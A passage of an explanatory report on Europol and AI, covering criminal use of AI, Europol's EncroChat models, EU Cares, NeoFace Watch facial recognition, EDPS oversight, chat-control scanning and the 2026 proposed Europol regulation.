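| Better malicious code | Europol reports coding help for fraudsters and ransomware groups | Confirmed in part; the effect on attacks is unknown |
| Chatbots combined with sound, pictures or video | Europol reports voice bots that screen fraud victims | Confirmed for voice; no figures on its spread |
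| Dark LLMs as a key criminal business | Offers on criminal platforms; no published sales figures | A market exists; its importance is unproven |
| Crime easier than ever without prior knowledge | Tests of what models provide; no direct measurement of uplift | Plausible but unproven |
| More propaganda that is harder to recognise | Little evidence in the IOCTA | Not settled |

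## How does Europol use AI itself, and who oversees it?

Europol uses AI mainly to sort through material that its analysts could not read in full. SIENA, its messaging system, can translate users' messages into English, and other software forwards reports of child abuse images or compares faces. Europol has also published principles for police use of AI, but its own projects have not always met them.

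### What Europol tells police forces

*AI and policing* (2024) is the Europol Innovation Lab's guide to AI for police. It covers some modest uses, such as software that pulls names and phone numbers out of seized messages without an officer reading the rest, or groups burglaries by how the burglar got in. It also covers more contentious ones, such as the Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts each week where and when burglaries, robberies and bicycle thefts are likely. The Lab thought LLMs could help write reports and summarise information, provided they ran in a secure environment.

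The Lab's showcase was EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, which French and Dutch police broke into in 2020. Europol counts more than 115 million intercepted conversations, 6,558 arrests and almost €740 million in seized funds. These figures show the value of the messages, but they don't measure what AI added to ordinary analysis.

The guide describes the risks of using AI in policing. If police patrolled a neighbourhood too heavily in the past, their records will contain more crime from there. A system trained on those records may then recommend more patrols, which find more crime. Many models also produce results without an explanation, which makes it harder for a defendant to challenge them. The Lab recommended auditing systems before and during use, and having a human decide what to do with any result.

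The guide also explains the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, which sets stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. The Act bans several practices that matter to police:

- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- collecting pictures of faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a database;
- using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions;
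- identifying people at a distance, in real time, in public places.

The last ban has exceptions for finding victims, preventing terrorist attacks and threats to life, and locating people suspected of serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing this. Police then need an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights and permission from a judge or independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and request permission within 24 hours. Many other police systems, though not deepfake detection or crime analytics, count as high-risk and so need risk assessments, good data and human oversight. The Lab welcomed the exceptions but warned that compliance would take police forces time and money. It worked with several partners to build CC4AI, a free tool that helps police check their systems against the Act.

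An older project, Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI), tries to turn general principles into a procedure. Europol runs it with CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University in Britain. According to Sheffield Hallam University's *Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI)*, the partners consulted experts and more than 6,000 members of the public in 30 countries, and drew twelve principles from the results. These include legality, explainability, independence and redress for people wronged by a system.

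Before a police force puts an AI system into operation, it uses a self-assessment tool to produce an "AI Accountability Agreement", which records what the force has done to comply. Because the force assesses itself, the record protects the public only if someone outside the force can read and challenge it.

### The EncroChat models

More than 50 Europol analysts worked on messages from EncroChat and a similar network, Sky ECC, according to *AI solutions to tackle operational challenges*, slides by the Lab's head, Mounier (2024). Europol wanted software to reduce their workload. It planned seven machine learning models that would run once over the whole EncroChat dataset and help analysts decide which messages to check, according to *Hungry for data*, a 2025 Computer Weekly investigation based on internal documents.

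Europol must consult the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that supervises its handling of personal data, before it starts new, risky kinds of processing. According to Computer Weekly, Europol first argued that the models did not require consultation. The EDPS disagreed and gave its view in March 2021 in its *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol*, published in 2022. The redacted text does not name EncroChat, but it concerns models for sorting decrypted messages in a joint investigation from the same period.

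The EDPS found that Europol's formal notification contained no description of the processing. It accepted that Europol could use models to analyse data from an investigation, but doubted that the law also let it train them on that data. Europol argued that it had reduced the risk of bias by starting with ready-made models that had not been trained only on police data. One of these models compared faces and had scored 99.8 per cent on a standard test. The EDPS asked whether that accuracy held for people of different ages and ethnic groups, which Europol had not explained.

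The EDPS also wanted Europol to label any information a model had produced. Otherwise, a mistake could spread through several databases before anyone noticed, and staff would struggle to trace it. The EDPS considered the planned human checks meaningful, but concluded that it did not have enough information to judge whether the project was legal.

In January 2021, Europol told the EDPS that it did not intend to write a specific policy on training models with operational data. By June it had a general policy on machine learning, *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021). In September, ten EDPS inspectors went to The Hague. Computer Weekly reports that they found almost no records of how Europol had monitored the training while building the models. The documents they received dated from after development had stopped, and Europol had not considered the risks of bias or statistical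 error.

Europol never used the seven models in an investigation. It seems to have continued with the broader plan, since the EDPS later reviewed a project with the same name as the 2021 one, according to the title of the EDPS's *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's 'Machine Learning Toolbox'* (2025). In *AI and policing*, the Lab cited consultation with the EDPS as a sign that the EncroChat analysis had respected data protection, but did not mention that the EDPS had been unable to confirm this for the models.

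### The sandbox

The 2022 regulation settled the legal doubt about training models on personal data. Testing on real data can be useful because a model that works on clear public photographs may fail on blurred pictures from a seized phone.

Staff copy the data each project needs into the Lab's isolated sandbox, which only authorised people can access. The executive director must approve each project and inform the EDPS before it begins. Nobody may use the results to take action against the people in the data, and Europol must delete the copies afterwards. In the AI Act, a "regulatory sandbox" is instead a scheme in which developers test new AI systems under an authority's supervision.

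According to Computer Weekly, an internal roadmap from 2023 listed 25 possible models, including ones to recognise objects, work out where a picture was taken and detect deepfakes. In February 2025 Europol's director at the time, Catherine De Bolle, told lawmakers that the agency had sent the EDPS ten data protection impact assessments. Three concerned new models, and the rest were updates.

### EU Cares

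American technology companies must report suspected CSAM on their services to the child protection centre NCMEC, which passes reports to police abroad. Europol processed these reports for Europe by hand until there were too many. In October 2023 it introduced EU Cares, which downloads the material, compares it with Europol's databases and sends the results to the countries concerned almost immediately. Computer Weekly calls EU Cares Europol's first in-house AI model, although the tasks the magazine describes are mostly automated transfer and matching.

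Speed matters when a child may still be in danger, but an error can make an innocent person a suspect in a heavily stigmatised crime. Europol had recognised that NCMEC could send wrong information and that the system could match a report to the wrong person. The EDPS still found that Europol had not fully assessed the risks of automation, and it asked for more protection against errors. Europol agreed to mark suspect data as "unconfirmed", improve its alerts for anomalies and get better at removing reports that NCMEC had withdrawn.

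EU Cares had delivered 780,000 referrals by January 2025. Europol has not published how many were wrong. Computer Weekly compared the system with Germany's, in which federal police receive reports directly from NCMEC. The German police found that 48.3 per cent of the 205,728 reports they received in 2024 were not relevant under German criminal law. This raises concerns about the quality of incoming reports, but it does not measure EU Cares' error rate, because the German reports did not pass through Europol's system and a report can be accurate without describing a crime in Germany.

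The EDPS looked at this area again in July 2025. According to its *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026), Europol checked CSAM data from private parties inconsistently and did not sufficiently document its checks that the data fell within its mandate. The summary does not name EU Cares.

### NeoFace Watch

Europol's older facial recognition system, FACE, could search about a million images by mid-2020. Europol chose NeoFace Watch, a commercial product from the Japanese company NEC, to replace or supplement it. An analyst submits a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the most similar faces in the database.

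When Europol consulted it, the EDPS warned that the software might be less accurate for children, and that running the old and new systems side by side could produce inconsistent results. It asked for a six-month pilot to find an acceptable accuracy threshold. Europol excluded children under 12 and signed a contract with NEC in October 2024. Europol had cited tests by NIST, the American standards institute, to support its choice, but NIST noted in one report that it had not used pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras, the kind Europol would be searching with. Computer Weekly also found a NIST result in which NEC's algorithm had an error rate of up to 38 per cent on photographs taken in poor light. NEC replied that its product had ranked first in NIST's most recent tests.

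The public summary of the July 2025 inspection blacks out product names, but it describes a new central system running in parallel with an old one, a situation the EDPS had warned about. Europol was still using the old model to generate leads from pictures that did not meet its current quality standards. The new system always returned 50 candidates, although the EDPS had recommended a minimum score or a shorter list. If the person isn't in the database, the analyst has to reject all 50.

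Inspectors had no particular concerns about the trained staff who reviewed the matches. But the system did not record the candidates' scores or the order in which they appeared, so an auditor could not tell whether an analyst had simply accepted the top candidate. Europol told Computer Weekly in 2025 that a unit working on child sexual exploitation was using NeoFace Watch.

### Scanning private messages

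In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse that critics call "chat control". It could require companies to search private messages for CSAM, including messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. Companies could do this with client-side scanning, in which software checks a picture on the user's device before encryption.

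At a 2022 meeting with a senior Commission official, Europol suggested that the technology could also look for other kinds of content, according to minutes that Computer Weekly obtained. The minutes record Europol's view that "all data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement", and that it needed good data to train algorithms. Europol also urged the Commission to avoid limits in the AI Act on police use of AI.

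Europol was also in touch with Thorn, an American non-profit that develops software for detecting CSAM and campaigned for the proposal. In 2022 a Europol official asked Thorn for help getting access to detection models from a project Thorn had taken part in, so that Europol could evaluate them. Thorn later presented its own model at Europol's headquarters, and the two were still discussing it in May 2025. Europol told Computer Weekly that it had not considered "a single AI model from Thorn" for use and that there was no collaboration on models in use or intended for use. The emails show regular contact with an organisation that had an interest in the proposed law, but they don't disprove Europol's statement, because evaluating a model is different from planning to deploy it. Europol has withheld some of the emails entirely.

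A detector accurate enough to be very useful in an investigation can still do badly when it searches everybody's messages. Suppose that people send a million images, of which 100 are illegal, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It produces 99 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly ten out of eleven alerts concern innocent images. If police run the same detector on a million images from seized computers, and half of those are illegal, it produces 495,000 correct alerts and only 500 false ones.

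The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed a position in November 2025 that left out compulsory scanning. The matter was still in dispute in July 2026, when the European Parliament called for an exemption for end-to-end encryption, according to a Eunews headline (2026). The two institutions reached a deal in June on a separate directive that covers criminal offences and time limits for prosecution (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026).

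### Who checks Europol

The EDPS is the only one of Europol's four main overseers that can force it to change how it handles data. It can inspect the agency, demand information and order it to delete or stop processing data. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to erase datasets older than six months if the agency had not yet sorted the people in them into categories such as suspects, victims and witnesses. EDPS (2022) explained that such data could include people with no established link to crime. That summer, however, EU lawmakers changed the rules, effectively legalising Europol's practice, and the EDPS called for scrapping the new provisions, according to ITPro's *EU watchdog fights against rules permitting Europol's ‘unlawful’ data practices*. The EDPS's remit is limited to data protection, which covers only part of what can go wrong when police use AI.

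The Fundamental Rights Officer, a post that Europol filled in 2023, has a wider remit but much less power. The officer works inside the agency, and Europol does not have to follow the officer's advice. In November 2024 the officer warned that NeoFace Watch could produce false matches and harm the right to a fair trial, but cleared it for use. In several reports, the officer admitted that no tools existed for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights. Europol had by then helped to develop AP4AI, a project that concerns accountability more broadly. The officer's statement may therefore be technically correct, but it is hard to see why the officer was not using AP4AI as a starting point.

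The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, made up of members of the European Parliament and national parliaments, can question Europol's leaders and request documents, but cannot block a project. When the group asked for a detailed report on the AI programme, Europol sent four pages on its general procedures, with no substantive information about the systems. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the group, told Computer Weekly that it remained very hard to assess the risks.

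The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about poor administration, including refusals to release documents, and can recommend remedies but not impose them. Computer Weekly's reporters had five complaints about Europol pending in 2025. In preliminary findings, the Ombudsman questioned Europol's vague explanations of how releasing documents would endanger its work. Europol argues that details in its impact assessments could help criminals. It also told the Ombudsman that parliamentary scrutiny already provides much of its accountability, though the parliamentarians had received only the four-page paper.

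### The proposed new regulation

On 24 June 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the Europol Regulation. The biggest data change in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is to how Europol applies the categories of people behind the EDPS's 2022 order. At present, Europol should in principle process information only about people who fit one of these categories, with exceptions. Under the proposal, it would have to distinguish between categories only "where applicable and as far as possible". It could also process data about other people when necessary and proportionate, provided that it kept the data separate, informed its own data protection officer and deleted the data once they had served their purpose.

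The proposal would explicitly empower Europol to build, host and supply shared AI tools for police across the EU. Research projects would still need authorisation and an isolated environment, but these safeguards would not apply when Europol develops or deploys an existing tool whose purpose and scope stay the same. In urgent cases, Europol could notify the EDPS, start processing data and consult the EDPS properly afterwards. The proposal would also create a Capabilities and Innovation Service and let Europol take part in projects funded by a new European Competitiveness Fund.

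Part of the Commission's case is that criminals use AI and produce enormous quantities of digital evidence, and that no country can efficiently build all the tools it needs alone. Most datasets now reach Europol unsorted, so analysts often cannot tell who is a suspect until they have analysed the data. The Commission also argues that prior consultation can delay new tools, and cites its own review, which found no evidence that the powers granted in 2022 had harmed fundamental rights. That finding is less reassuring because so little about the systems is public. The formal impact assessment left out technology development, on the grounds that it already had broad support, so the parts of the proposal on building AI tools did not get the scrutiny that the data rules received.

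The EDPS supports a stronger Europol but objected in August that the agency could hold data about people with no established link to an investigation for a long, unspecified period. It asked for stricter limits on purposes and storage, and clear criteria for when processing is necessary, according to Eunews' *Europol*. Rights groups were harsher. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* that Europol would decide what is urgent, and could also go ahead if the EDPS did not respond within two months. EDRi considers the internal data protection officer too weak and too dependent on Europol to take over work from the EDPS. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) criticised the "unprecedented access" to personal data from current and potential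 cross-border investigations.

The earlier cases support these objections. Outside review of the EncroChat models found missing records and unexamined bias before any investigation used the software. The EDPS gave advice on facial recognition in advance and still found the problems about two years later. A review after an urgent launch would have to correct a system that police already rely on.

The Parliament and the Council must both agree before the proposal becomes law, and neither appears to have settled its position by early December 2026. Europol will have a new executive director, Jürgen Ebner, during the negotiations. The Council of the EU's *Europol* (2026) announced his appointment on 3 December.
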